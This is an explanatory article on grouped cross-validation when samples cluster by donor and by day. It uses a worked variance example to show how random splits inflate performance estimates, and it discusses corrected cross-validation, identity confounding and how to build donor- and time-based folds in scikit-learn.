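# Grouped cross-validation by donor and by time point: leakage between groups and inflated estimates of generalisation

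## What cross-validation estimates when samples come in groups

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on new data. An analyst holds out part of a data set, fits the model to the rest, and scores the model's predictions on the held-out part. The method is standard in studies that have one data set and cannot easily collect another, as in much of medicine and biology. *Cross-validation*, a guide page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that holding out data is necessary because a model that merely repeated its stored training labels would score perfectly on its training data but be useless on anything else.

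A sample here is one row of data, such as one cell, recording or image slice. Cross-validation runs into difficulty when samples come in groups, such as thousands of cells from one blood donor or hundreds of recordings from one patient. A held-out cell then has similar cells from the same donor in the training set. Whether future cells will too depends on how the model will be used.

### The k-fold procedure

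The commonest form is k-fold cross-validation, and it runs like this:

1. Shuffle the n samples and deal them into k parts of roughly equal size, the folds. Analysts usually take k to be 5 or 10.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model to the other k − 1 folds.
3. Predict every sample in the first fold and record the loss for each, a number for how wrong the prediction was. It might be the squared difference from the true value, or 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one.
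4. Do the same with each remaining fold, fitting the model from scratch every time.
5. Average the n losses.

Each sample gets one prediction from a model fitted without it. The cross-validation estimate is the mean loss over these predictions, CV = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), where L is the loss function, yᵢ is the true value for sample i, and ŷᵢ is the prediction from the model fitted without the fold that contains i.

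The average estimates the generalisation error, which is the expected loss on a new sample. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write this error as the expected value of L(Y, f(X)), where f is the prediction rule and the pair (X, Y) comes from a target distribution, the population in which the model will be used. Nearly all disputes about how to split grouped data are about what that target distribution should be.

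Cross-validation fits k models and normally discards them all before a final fit to the full data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *Cross-validation* that the score estimates the average error of models fitted to many other training sets from the same population. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they also proved that, once the input features are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the final model. The score therefore describes the fitting procedure rather than the final model. With grouped data, its meaning depends on whether the other training sets contain other cells from the same four donors or cells from four different donors.

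The usual justification for k-fold cross-validation assumes that samples are independent draws from a single distribution. Under that assumption, samples are interchangeable between folds, and any randomly chosen held-out set represents future samples as well as any other such set.

### Groups, splits and leakage

A group is a set of samples that share a source and so resemble one another. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) call groups clusters in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, and give households, schools and companies as examples. Samples in a group may have similar labels, similar features, or both. A sample can also belong to more than one group. For example, a cell can be grouped by donor and by day.

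In a simple model of grouped data, Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019, *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*) write the outcome of sample j in group i as the sum of an effect of its measured features, a number bᵢ shared by all samples in the group, and noise specific to the sample. A model trained on group i can learn bᵢ and use it to predict other samples from that group, which inflates scores when a group is split between training and test sets. If a group is absent from training, the training data contain no information about its b.

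A random split assigns each sample to training or test by chance, regardless of its group, so one donor's samples usually fall on both sides. A grouped split keeps all of a group's samples on the same side. In the clinical literature, these approaches are called record-wise and subject-wise cross-validation, respectively, and *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compares them. For grouped splits, scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* makes folds that share no groups and places each group in the test set exactly once.

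Leakage is information that reaches the model in training or evaluation but will not be available when the model is used. Baygin and colleagues argue that what counts as leakage depends on the time of prediction, the target population and the intended use, and that no universal list of forbidden variables can replace this definition. Having the same donor in both training and test data is therefore leakage if the model will be used on new donors, but it matches the intended use if the model will continue to be used on that same donor.

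### Four donors on four days

In an invented example, four donors, A to D, each give stem cells, and a laboratory grows each donor's cells in a separate dish. All four cultures start on the same morning. On days 1, 2, 3 and 4, the laboratory takes 2,000 cells from each dish and measures their gene activity and the amount of one protein on their surface. This gives a grid of 16 blocks, one for each donor on each day, with 32,000 cells in all. The model predicts the amount of protein from gene activity.

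Random five-fold cross-validation on these data holds out 6,400 cells at a time, about 400 from each block, and leaves the other 1,600 or so cells of each block in training. Holding out a single cell at a time increases the overlap, because 1,999 cells of the same block stay in training. Repeating the random split many times and averaging does not help either. Baygin and colleagues warn that repetition can produce a stable score for the wrong task, since the signals peculiar to each person remain on both sides of every split.

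Suppose instead that the analyst trains only on donors A, B and C and only on days 1 to 3. Every block in the grid now stands in one of four relations to the training data:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, unseen day |
| Donor B | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, unseen day |
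| Donor C | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, seen day | seen donor, unseen day |
| Donor D | unseen donor, seen day | unseen donor, seen day | unseen donor, seen day | unseen donor, unseen day |

The training cells come from the nine blocks at the upper left, and a test of "seen donor, seen day" uses other cells from the same blocks. Each relation between test and training cells is a prediction target, a kind of new sample that an estimate can be about, and each matches a task people want to do.

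Predicting for a donor and day already in the training data amounts to filling in missing measurements. For example, a laboratory may measure genes in every cell but proteins in only some, and want a model to predict the rest. *scAnyOmics* (2026) describes a model that completes partial measurements in this way. One donor was in both the training and test data, and the researchers could not identify the donors in four other data sets. They tried a stricter grouping, but it left no test cells with all three types of measurement, so they kept the original split. They appropriately presented the results as tests on held-out samples and made no claim about independent donors.

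A harder variant of this target is to predict a block that is missing entirely. Suppose donor C's dish had spoiled on day 2. The model would still have trained on donor C on other days and on other donors on day 2, but never on the combination. A random split of the 32,000 cells does not measure performance on that task, because it never removes a whole block. Air-pollution data differ because each monitor yields one reading a day, so hiding a reading hides that combination of monitor and day entirely. For such data, Watson, Reid and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Prediction and Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data* that random cross-validation estimates what they call imputation error, the error of filling gaps in the records of monitors already in the network.

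A clinic that wants to diagnose people on their first visit needs predictions for an unseen donor on a seen day. *TEDDY* (2025) tests the donor part of this by training a family of large models of single-cell biology on cells from 524 donors, then using them to classify cells from 82 other donors into fourteen categories (thirteen diseases and healthy). In the invented example, day 3 is both a stage in the growth of a culture and a date on which someone prepared reagents and ran a machine. A new donor whose culture starts next month will reach that stage but cannot share that date.

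When a model forecasts for a known patient, the donor is in the training data but the day is not. *Generalized Bayesian Clustering with Regression for Unaligned Longitudinal Binary Data* (2026) applies this design to daily seizure records, holding out the last ten tracked days for each patient with a long enough record and predicting them from the earlier days. Time order matters because predicting day 4 from days 1 to 3 is forecasting, whereas predicting day 2 from days 1, 3 and 4 is interpolation, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

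The remaining case is an unseen donor on an unseen day. *TempoBridge* (2026) reports an experiment on stem cells that change type over several days. The researchers trained a model only on cells from days 0 and 3, kept all of each donor's cells on one side of the split, and predicted the cell populations of 15 held-out donors on days 1 and 2. The model received each held-out donor's day 0 cells as its starting point. An unseen donor is therefore one who contributed no training data, but the model may still have plenty of information about that donor when it makes its prediction.

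Fields without donors use the same four-way division. In drug discovery, the two axes are drugs and target proteins. Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression*, list four settings according to whether each member of a pair appeared in training, and warn that an analyst who ignores the distinction may choose the wrong model as well as misjudge its error. A recommender system can do well for new users and badly for new items. Karmitsa, Pahikkala and Airola (2026), in *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick*, say that neural networks and matrix factorisation dominate when both members of the pair appeared in training, while kernel methods, which predict from measured similarity to the training examples, compete strongly when one or both are new.

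### Imitating the intended use

The model's intended use should determine which of the four targets to estimate. Saeb and colleagues say that the relationship between the training and test data should match the relationship between the training data and the data that arrive in clinical use. Hornung and colleagues add that the training part of each split should represent the full data set behind the final model. These two requirements can conflict. Holding out donor D imitates the arrival of a new patient, but it leaves three donors for training, while the final model will have four.

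Rabinowicz and Rosset proved the rule as a theorem. Cross-validation is unbiased if the training folds and the hidden fold have the same joint distribution as the real training set and the real new sample, because the expected loss depends only on that distribution. (The theorem ignores the small difference in size between the training folds and the full data.) The samples therefore need not be independent, although many textbooks and papers suggest they must be. The thing to check is whether the training folds carry more information about the hidden samples than the real training set will carry about the new ones. A random split is fine for predicting further cells from the same 16 blocks, where the amount of information is the same, but it overestimates the model's performance on a fifth donor, about whom the real training set carries less.

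Official guidance tends to cover all this with the word "independent". The British government's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles* calls for training data that are independent of the test data, and for data that represent the intended patients. Saeb and colleagues point out that the meaning of "independent" depends on the use. Diagnosis requires test data from different people, whereas tracking a patient over time requires test data from different times in the same person's record.

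In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little, who had reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, objected to the form in which they stated the rule. He considered data in which each sample, including the identity of the person it comes from, is drawn independently from a mixture. A random split gives two halves with the same distribution, but a subject-wise split does not, because each person's samples are distributed differently from everyone else's. He argued that the subject-wise estimate is therefore the faulty one. His example was clinical data in which every subject's distribution of the plotted feature differed significantly from that of the rest.

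The argument is correct for one target, the seen donor. If future samples come from the same mixture, they come from the same handful of people. A new patient is a component that the mixture lacked, and Little's evidence that people differ sharply is a reason to expect poor predictions for that patient. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, distinguished the cases more clearly. When the goal is to predict for new subjects, the analyst should average the error over subjects and keep each subject's data together. When the goal is a prognosis that draws on a subject's past, the analyst should take the subject as given and spread that person's data across training and test. He also wrote that no single split suits every problem. None of the four targets is correct in general, and a score from a random split is wrong only when someone reads it as an estimate for new donors or new days.

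Little's second objection still holds. Suppose all the healthy subjects in a study are younger than the sick ones. A model could learn to detect age and still score highly under a subject-wise split, because the held-out subjects follow the same pattern. It would then fail in a clinic where healthy old people come in for a check.

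## How shared donors and shared days raise the score

When a random split puts cells from one donor or one day in both the training and test sets, the score can rise in two ways. A model that predicts an amount, such as the level of a protein, can learn what is typical of a donor or day and apply it to the test cells. A model that predicts a label, such as a diagnosis, can recognise the donor and repeat the label that person had in training. The size of the first effect can be calculated from a few variances.

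### Four errors from one data set

With two kinds of group, the outcome of a cell is a sum of four parts:

y = f(x) + u + s + ε

Here f(x) is the effect of the cell's measured features x, u is the effect of its donor, s is the effect of its day, and ε is noise specific to the cell. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, use this structure for data in which researchers sample the same entities on several days. A gene variant that raises the protein in every cell of one person would produce a donor effect, and a strong batch of reagent would produce a day effect. The model treats donor effects as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and treats day effects the same way.

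Suppose that, in the grid of four donors and four days, the variance is 4 for donor effects, 1 for day effects and 1 for noise. Suppose too that gene activity carries no information about the protein, so f(x) is a constant μ, unknown to the analyst. The model uses only the donor and day of each cell. It trains on donors A, B and C on days 1 to 3, with very many cells in each of these nine blocks. Its prediction for a new cell is the most relevant training average.

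Suppose a test cell comes from donor A on day 1. The training cells from the same block average μ + u_A + s₁, because there are so many of them that their noise almost cancels. The only prediction error is the test cell's own noise, so the mean squared error is 1. A random split of the cells in all 16 blocks gives the same figure, because every test cell has other cells from its block in the training set.

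For a cell from donor A on day 4, the best prediction is donor A's average over days 1 to 3, which is μ + u_A + (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3. It has the right donor effect but the mean of the three earlier day effects in place of s₄. The prediction is off by s₄ − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 + ε. The variances of independent terms add, and the mean of three day effects has a third of the variance of one, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.33.

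For a cell from donor D on day 1, the model can use the average of donors A, B and C on that day. This captures the day effect but not donor D's effect, so the prediction is off by u_D minus the mean of the other three donors' effects, plus noise. The error is 4 + 4/3 + 1 = 6.33.

For a cell from donor D on day 4, neither the donor nor the day appears in the training data. The best prediction is the average of all nine blocks, and the errors from the donor and the day add together, for a total of 4 + 4/3 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 7.67. In each of the four cases, no other unbiased weighting of the block averages gives a lower error.

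A random split thus gives an error of 1 for a model whose error on a new donor is more than six times as large. Collecting more cells from the same donors would not change that gap, because neither the 4 nor the 4/3 depends on the number of cells. Adding donors helps a little. With m donors in training, the error for a new donor on a seen day is 4(1 + 1/m) + 1, which is 6 for four donors, 5.2 for twenty, and never less than 5. To go lower, the model needs features that predict the donor effect. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between donors, here 4 out of 6, and a high value is a warning sign that a random split may understate the error on new donors.

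Someone who knew μ and predicted it for every cell would have an error of 6, the total variance. The model does worse than this on new donors and new days, with an error of 7.67. These figures are all expectations over many possible sets of donors and days, so the error for one particular new donor can be far from 6.33.

If a spoiled dish instead leaves donor C's block for day 2 missing, the error depends on whether donor and day effects simply add. If they do, the model can take donor C's level on day 1 and add the change from day 1 to day 2 learned from donor A. This recovers the missing block's level exactly, so the error is 1, matching the random-split estimate. But real donors may each react to a given day in their own way. If these reactions have a variance of 1, the random-split estimate is still 1, but the error on the missing block rises to 2.64, even with the best unbiased weighting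 of the other 15 blocks.

The example also treats the days as unrelated, but neighbouring days often resemble each other. A test sample taken soon after the training period shares part of its day effect with the training data, so the model predicts it better than a sample from a distant day. Atanasov et al. (2025), in *Risk and Cross Validation in Ridge Regression with Correlated Samples*, worked out how much such test points underestimate long-run error in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

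### The general formula for the bias

Rabinowicz and Rosset proved that, for squared error, ordinary cross-validation is unbiased when a held-out sample is related to its training folds in the same way that a future sample will be related to the real training set. Yuval and Rosset extended the theorem to any loss function.

When the condition fails, the bias has a simple form. Call it w, the true expected error minus the expected cross-validation estimate. For squared error, expand the loss on one sample:

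(y − ŷ)² = ŷ² − 2ŷy + y²

Take the expected value of each term for a future sample, and subtract its expected value for a held-out sample in cross-validation. The y² terms cancel if future outcomes have the same distribution as present ones. The ŷ² terms cancel if predictions have the same distribution in cross-validation and in use. Only the middle term remains. The expected value of ŷy is the covariance of ŷ and y plus the product of their means, and the products of means cancel as well. This leaves

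w = 2 Cov(ŷ, y) in cross-validation − 2 Cov(ŷ, y) in use.

Predictions and outcomes also vary together because both depend on the features, as they should in a good model. This covariance is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. The bias is the extra covariance that arises because the held-out sample's donor or day also influenced the training outcomes.

Yuval and Rosset show that the same reasoning works for any loss of the form L₁(ŷ) − L₂(ŷ)·y + L₃(y). L₂(ŷ) replaces 2ŷ, its value for squared error, in the covariances. When the outcome is 0 or 1, every loss function has this form. For the plain error rate, L₂(ŷ) is 2ŷ − 1. For cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities, it is the logarithm of the predicted odds.

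The formula can be applied to a crude model that ignores donors and days and predicts the average of all training cells for every cell. Under a random split of the 16 blocks, that average covers four donors and four days, including the test cell's own donor and day. The expected squared difference between a draw and the mean of four draws that include it is three quarters of the variance of one draw, so the estimated error is 3 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75. For a new donor on a new day, the true error is (4 + 1) + (1 + 0.25) + 1 = 7.25.

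The gap of 2.5 is twice the average covariance between the test cell and the 16 training blocks. One block shares both donor and day with the test cell (covariance 5), three share only the donor (covariance 4), three share only the day (covariance 1), and nine share neither (covariance 0). The average is 20/16 = 1.25. In use, the covariance is zero because a new donor on a new day had no influence on the training data.

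The random split understates this model's error even though the model has no term for donors. Rabinowicz and Rosset make the same point about generalised least squares, a regression method that estimates only the effects of the features and does not predict each group's own effect. The estimated coefficients still absorb some of the group effects in the training data, and these affect the predictions for held-out members of the same groups. Whether a bias exists depends on how the data arose and on the intended use, and the choice of algorithm changes only its size.

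The covariance formula does not fit the four errors of the worked example, because there the prediction rule changes with the target. A cell from a seen block gets its own block's average, and a cell from an unseen donor gets an average over several donors, which varies less. The ŷ² terms then no longer cancel. Rabinowicz and Rosset give a fuller expression for squared error that keeps them. Its extra terms are the change in the variance of the predictions and the change in their squared bias, and the latter is zero here:

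| Real target | Covariance difference | Change in variance of predictions | True error minus random-split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen donor, unseen day | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4.33 − 5 = −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Unseen donor, seen day | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2.33 − 5 = −2.67 | 5.33 |
| Unseen donor, unseen day | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1.67 − 5 = −3.33 | 6.67 |

Adding the random split's error of 1 to each value in the last column recovers 2.33, 6.33 and 7.67. Applying the covariance formula alone would have overcorrected in all three rows. In their simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, Yuval and Rosset satisfy the assumption by predicting from the features alone, both in cross-validation and in use, as one would have to for a new entity.

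The assumption also fails if future samples differ from the present ones in ways other than coming from new donors and days. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of a model that uses time as a feature and predicts for times beyond the range of its training data, and they say this case needs further research. Forecasting a patient's next month is an example, so the formula does not cover one of the most common uses of data grouped by day.

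### Correcting the estimate instead of the folds

An analyst who can estimate w can keep the ordinary folds and add the correction to the score. Rabinowicz and Rosset call the result CVc, for corrected cross-validation:

CVc = CV + w

For linear models, the correction has a closed form. The prediction for a held-out sample is a weighted sum of training outcomes, so its covariance with the sample's true outcome is the sum of each training outcome's covariance with that true outcome, using the same weights, as in the calculation with 16 blocks. The analyst needs the weights, which come from the model, and the variances of the group effects, which usually must be estimated from the data.

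Other models have no such shortcut, and Yuval and Rosset estimate the covariance by simulation, with a method called the parametric bootstrap. If the target is a known donor on a new day, it runs as follows:

1. Fit the full model to all the data, to get estimates of f and of the variances of the donor and day effects.
2. Draw a set of donor effects from the estimated distribution.
3. Keeping those donor effects, draw a set of day effects, and generate a new outcome for every sample from its real features and its simulated effects.
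4. Refit the model to the simulated outcomes without the fold that contains sample i, predict sample i, and record L₂(ŷᵢ) next to its simulated outcome.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and compute the covariance of the two recorded quantities.
6. Repeat from step 2 with new donor effects, and average the covariances over all repeats and all samples.

Steps 3 to 5 hold the donor effects fixed because a future sample from the same donor will share them. Any covariance they cause is a legitimate advantage, so the correction includes only the covariance caused by the day effects. If the target is a new donor on a new day, the analyst redraws both kinds of effect every time, and a single loop is enough.

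The method takes a lot of computation because every repeat means fitting the model again, so Yuval and Rosset offer approximations. For regression models, they replace each refit with a quick adjustment to the coefficients of the original fit. For neural networks, they either start each refit from the trained network and stop early, or refit only the last layer. They expect both neural-network versions to make the correction too small, because the predictions cannot change as much as in a full refit.

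The correction is accurate on average in simulations. Rabinowicz and Rosset generated data sets of 400 samples in eight clusters of 50, with five subclusters in each, and fitted generalised least squares. The true error on entirely new clusters was 60.00. Over 1,000 data sets, CVc averaged 60.1, both when they supplied the true variances and when they estimated them from the data, while plain cross-validation underestimated the error on average. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 across data sets, so an estimate from one data set could easily be off by a fifth.

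Yuval and Rosset ran a similar test with count outcomes, using ten entities, five days and 110 samples, over 1,000 training sets. The full bootstrap was unbiased both for new entities on new days and for the same entities on new days. The quick approximation kept some bias, though much less than plain cross-validation. In the simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, they compared three models that used 2, 7 or all 10 of the features. CVc ranked them correctly by their true cross-entropy on new entities and days, while plain cross-validation ranked them in reverse order.

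In each test on real data, the researchers trained on a small random set of groups, computed both estimates, and compared them with the error on many other groups.

| Study | Task | Training groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinowicz and Rosset | Amount of a purchase on Black Friday | 100 customers of one shop | CVc closer to the true error for all three models, and it picked the model that was really best, which plain cross-validation did not |
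| Rabinowicz and Rosset | House values in California | 700 map locations | CVc closer to the true error for all three models, and it picked the best one |
| Yuval and Rosset | Whether a celebrity smiles in a photograph | 100 people, about 2,000 images | The correction removed most of the bias |
| Yuval and Rosset | Whether a New York Airbnb listing has hot water | 100 small city blocks, about 2,000 listings | The bias shrank, most clearly for the error rate and less for cross-entropy |

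Plain cross-validation understated the error most for the model with the most features in the shop data, and for the models with the fewest features in the housing data. The bias can therefore favour a model that is too complex or one that is too simple.

CVc depends on an accurate variance model. These tests used 100 or more groups to estimate the spread between groups on real data, and 8 to 10 in the simulations. An analyst with four donors would have to estimate the donor variance from four numbers, and the correction would inherit all of that uncertainty. The analyst also has to know or guess the correct covariance structure. Rabinowicz and Rosset stress that CVc remains valid when the prediction model is badly chosen, but not when the covariance is badly specified.

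### Recognising the donor

In many medical data sets the outcome is a diagnosis, and every sample from one person carries the same label. A flexible model can then score well without learning anything about the disease, by identifying whose sample it has and repeating that person's label from the training data. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) call this identity confounding in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*.

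Saeb and colleagues illustrate how shared donors raise the score with four invented people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten recordings, all at the same speed. Under a random split, each test recording has the same speed as training recordings from that person and no one else, so a model can diagnose it with 100% accuracy. If the analyst holds out whole people, a rule that calls slow walkers ill is right about half the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test sample the label of the most similar training sample, gets all four people wrong, because each person's closest neighbour in speed has the opposite diagnosis.

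Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each donor and uses the result to label all of that donor's samples. These labels have no connection to biology, so no model can predict them for a new donor better than chance. Let p be the probability that a test sample's nearest neighbour in the training data comes from the same donor. A nearest-neighbour classifier is always right when it does and right half the time otherwise, so its expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. If donors differ clearly in their features, p is close to 1 under a random split and the classifier looks nearly perfect. Under a split grouped by donor, p is 0 and the expected accuracy is 50%.

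The covariance formula gives the same answer. The error rate under the random split is (1 − p)/2. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its variance is 1/4. The prediction equals the outcome with probability p and is otherwise an unrelated coin flip, so the covariance of 2ŷ − 1 with y is p/2. Adding this to the random-split error rate gives 1/2, the true error. The formula's assumption holds exactly this time because the predictions are half zeros and half ones under either split.

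In practice, p depends on what the features contain. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) cut brain scans of 955 people into short segments and looked for each segment's nearest neighbour. With features that describe how strongly the activity of different brain regions moves together, the neighbour came from the same person 87% of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier on those features would agree with coin-flip labels about 93.5% of the time. The same test found almost no separation between people when it used features from three large pretrained brain models.

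Chaibub Neto and colleagues used random labels to build a test that can be run on real data. They shuffle the diagnoses among the people in a study, keeping all of one person's samples under one label, then train and score the classifier again, and repeat this many times. Shuffling removes any link between features and disease but keeps the link between features and person. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If the AUC under a random split stays high after shuffling, the classifier is using features that identify individual people.

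The first test used data from 20 simulated people, with ten features and no effect of disease. Samples from the same person resembled each other, as repeated measurements do. The random split gave an AUC of 0.80 and the grouped split 0.57. With shuffled labels, the random split still gave a median AUC of 0.77, so nearly all of the 0.80 came from the model recognising people.

The real data were smartphone voice recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 healthy men of the same ages, with at least 100 recordings each. The random split gave a high AUC of 0.952, but the median with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954, so the real diagnoses were no easier to predict than shuffled ones. Another 30 random splits led to the same conclusion. In recordings of similar volunteers tapping on the screen, recognition of individuals was also strong, but the real labels scored higher than the shuffled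 ones, so the tapping features did carry some information about the disease. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, also found that a Parkinson's voice classifier scored lower once they grouped recordings by person.

Max Little defended the random split for samples drawn independently from a mixture of people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated exactly this mixture, giving each person a different average and no disease effect. The samples were independent in Little's sense, but the random split still gave an AUC of 0.89, entirely from recognising people rather than detecting disease.

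Little and colleagues had also argued that the gap between the two kinds of split could arise because removing a whole person may remove a pattern that the model needs, so the model underfits and the grouped score is too low. Underfitting does occur. In the tapping data, the model detected the disease much more reliably under the grouped split when the study had 290 people instead of 22. But underfitting can only lower the grouped score, so it cannot explain how a random split reaches 0.954 on shuffled diagnoses.

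Adding people makes it harder for a classifier to recognise individuals, though it may take a great many. Saeb and colleagues simulated 4 to 32 people with ten features each and varied how much the people differed. With few people, larger differences steeply raised the error under a grouped split but hardly affected it under a random split, because the classifier had samples from nearly everyone. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew but remained at 32. When Saeb and colleagues tested the trained classifiers on ten new people, the grouped estimate was much closer to the true error. Ten features may not be enough to tell hundreds of people apart, but richer measurements can be, as the brain scans show.

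Grouping the folds by donor stops the score from rewarding a model for recognising people, but the model can still learn to recognise them. Little and Gaël Varoquaux agreed that a different split can measure the effect of a confounder but cannot fix it. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) measured how strongly identity was encoded in three large models pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. On four data sets, differences between people explained a share of the variation in the models' internal features that was 13 to 89 times what random features would show. Training the models further on the clinical labels raised that share in all 12 combinations of model and data set. In the data sets where one person's label changes between recordings, erasing the directions that encoded identity made the labels easier to read out, by 6 to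 12 percentage points in the main tests.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a good score under a grouped split is still ambiguous, because stable personal traits may happen to correlate with the diagnosis in one group of volunteers, as age did in Little's example.

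## Making folds by donor, by day and by both

Once an analyst has settled on a prediction target, the folds need to match it, and a random split will almost never produce folds that do. Cang and Sun (2026), in *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, calculate the chance that a held-out cell has at least one other cell from its group in training. For a group of m cells assigned at random to K folds, it is 1 − K^−(m−1). With five folds, that is 80% for a group of two cells and 99.8% for a group of five. The analyst therefore has to keep groups whole deliberately and decide whether the groups are donors, days or both.

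### Folds by donor

Grouped k-fold cross-validation deals out donors where ordinary k-fold deals out cells. The *GroupKFold* function in scikit-learn follows a simple rule, which anyone can read in the copy of the source code on GitVerse:

1. Count each donor's cells and order the donors from most cells to fewest.
2. Take the donors in that order and put each one in the fold that has the fewest cells so far.
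3. Use each fold once as the test set and train on the others.

Suppose five donors have 5,000, 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 2,000 cells, and the analyst wants two folds. The rule makes folds of 9,000 and 7,000 cells, although an even split is possible. Such uneven folds do little harm. A more important limit is that every day stays in the training set, so the procedure estimates performance for an unseen donor on a seen day.

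Leave-one-donor-out is the extreme case, with one fold per donor. It needs one model fit per donor, but each model trains on nearly the full data set. The larger training sets matter when donors are few. With the variances of the earlier example (4 for donors, 1 for days, 1 for noise), a final model trained on all four donors has an expected error of 6 on a new donor. Leave-one-donor-out trains on three donors and gives 6.33, while grouped cross-validation with two folds trains on two and gives 7. With hundreds of donors the gap nearly disappears, and Baygin and colleagues then consider grouped k-fold the better use of computing time.

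The column that defines the groups has to match the claim about generalisation. Medical data are often nested, with scans inside eyes, eyes inside patients and patients inside clinics. Leaving out one recording at a time still lets the model train on the same person's other recordings. Baygin and colleagues advise grouping by the level that will be new when the model is used and keeping all the data from each group in the same fold.

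If the outcome is a diagnosis, folds of similar size can still contain very different shares of sick donors. Stratified grouped k-fold is designed to even out the classes without splitting any donor. The prediction target is the same as for grouped k-fold. The scikit-learn version, *StratifiedGroupKFold*, places donors one at a time, starting with those whose class counts are most lopsided, and puts each in the fold that makes the class shares most equal across folds. The developers of scikit-learn warn in their user guide that this method can give uneven folds even when a perfect division exists. They recommend *GroupKFold* when the donors have similar class proportions. If fewer donors carry a class than there are folds, at least one fold will lack that class.

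If each donor has a single diagnosis, every leave-one-donor-out test set contains only one class, so its AUC is undefined. In *Privacy-Preserving Empathy Detection in Video Interactions* (2025), the researchers expected some one-class test sets, especially for people with few samples, even though each person could have samples of both classes.

A common remedy is to pool the held-out predictions from all folds and compute one AUC, which Baygin and colleagues generally prefer as the more transparent summary. With few donors, this AUC can be badly wrong. Suppose donors A and B are ill, C and D are healthy, and the model predicts every donor's risk as the share of ill donors in its training set. That share is 1/3 when an ill donor is held out and 2/3 when a healthy one is. Every healthy donor therefore gets a higher predicted risk than every ill one, and the pooled AUC is 0, although a useless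 model should get 0.5. The scikit-learn developers also caution against scoring pooled predictions that come from different models. An alternative is to hold out one ill and one healthy donor together, which gives four test pairs here. The model in the example then scores 0.5 on each pair, but only two donors are left for training.

### Folds by day

Leave-one-day-out puts all cells from one day in the test set and trains on the other days. Every donor remains in training, so each run tests prediction for seen donors on an unseen day. In the grid, the expected error is 2.33 for each of the four days because the example treats the days as unrelated. Real days usually follow on from each other, so the four runs are different tasks and their average mixes them. Predicting days 2 and 3 is interpolation, because they lie between training days. Predicting day 4 is extrapolation into the future,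 and predicting day 1 is extrapolation into the past.

Interpolating between days can be much easier than predicting later ones. Suppose that in the example each day's effect equals the previous day's effect plus an independent step with variance 1. If day 2 is predicted from the average of days 1 and 3, the error is half the difference between two steps, which has variance 1/2. Predicting day 4 from day 3 gives an error of one full step, with variance 1, and predicting two days ahead gives an error of two steps, with variance 2. Adding the test cell's noise variance of 1 makes the expected squared errors 1.5, 2 and 3.

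Single-cell researchers who model how cells change over time often report predictions for intermediate days separately from predictions for final days, as in *From Snapshots to Trajectories* (2026). *KoopCell* (2026) uses three tasks of increasing difficulty on each of its single-cell data sets, one of which follows mouse cells over 19 days. The easy task withholds intermediate days, the medium task withholds the final days, and the hard task withholds some of each.

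Other studies leave out only intermediate days. *Learning Explicit Single-Cell Dynamics Using ODE Representations* (2025) does this and adds a simple baseline that interpolates between the two neighbouring time points. Only the paper's own model beat that baseline on all three data sets. Scores on intermediate days therefore need such a baseline for comparison, and they give little support to claims about forecasting.

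For a forecast, the analyst should train only on days that come before the test day:

1. Put the days in order.
2. Train on day 1 and test on day 2.
3. Add day 2 to the training set and test on day 3.
4. Continue until the last day has served as the test day.

The early runs train on very little data, which raises the average error. With unrelated days, the expected errors for a seen donor are 3, 2.5 and 2.33. Their average is 2.61, whereas a final model trained on all four days would have an expected error of 2.25 on a fifth. In this case the last run gives the closest estimate of future performance, but it uses only one test day.

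The scikit-learn function for this design, *TimeSeriesSplit*, splits by row instead of by day, and it ignores group codes with only a warning. Sorting the 32,000 cells of the grid by day and applying the default of five splits gives a first run that trains on 5,335 cells, all from day 1, and tests on the next 5,333, of which 2,665 also come from day 1. The *gap* setting counts rows too, so a gap of 1 removes one cell instead of one day. The safe way is to apply the function to the list of distinct days and then look up the cells that belong to each.

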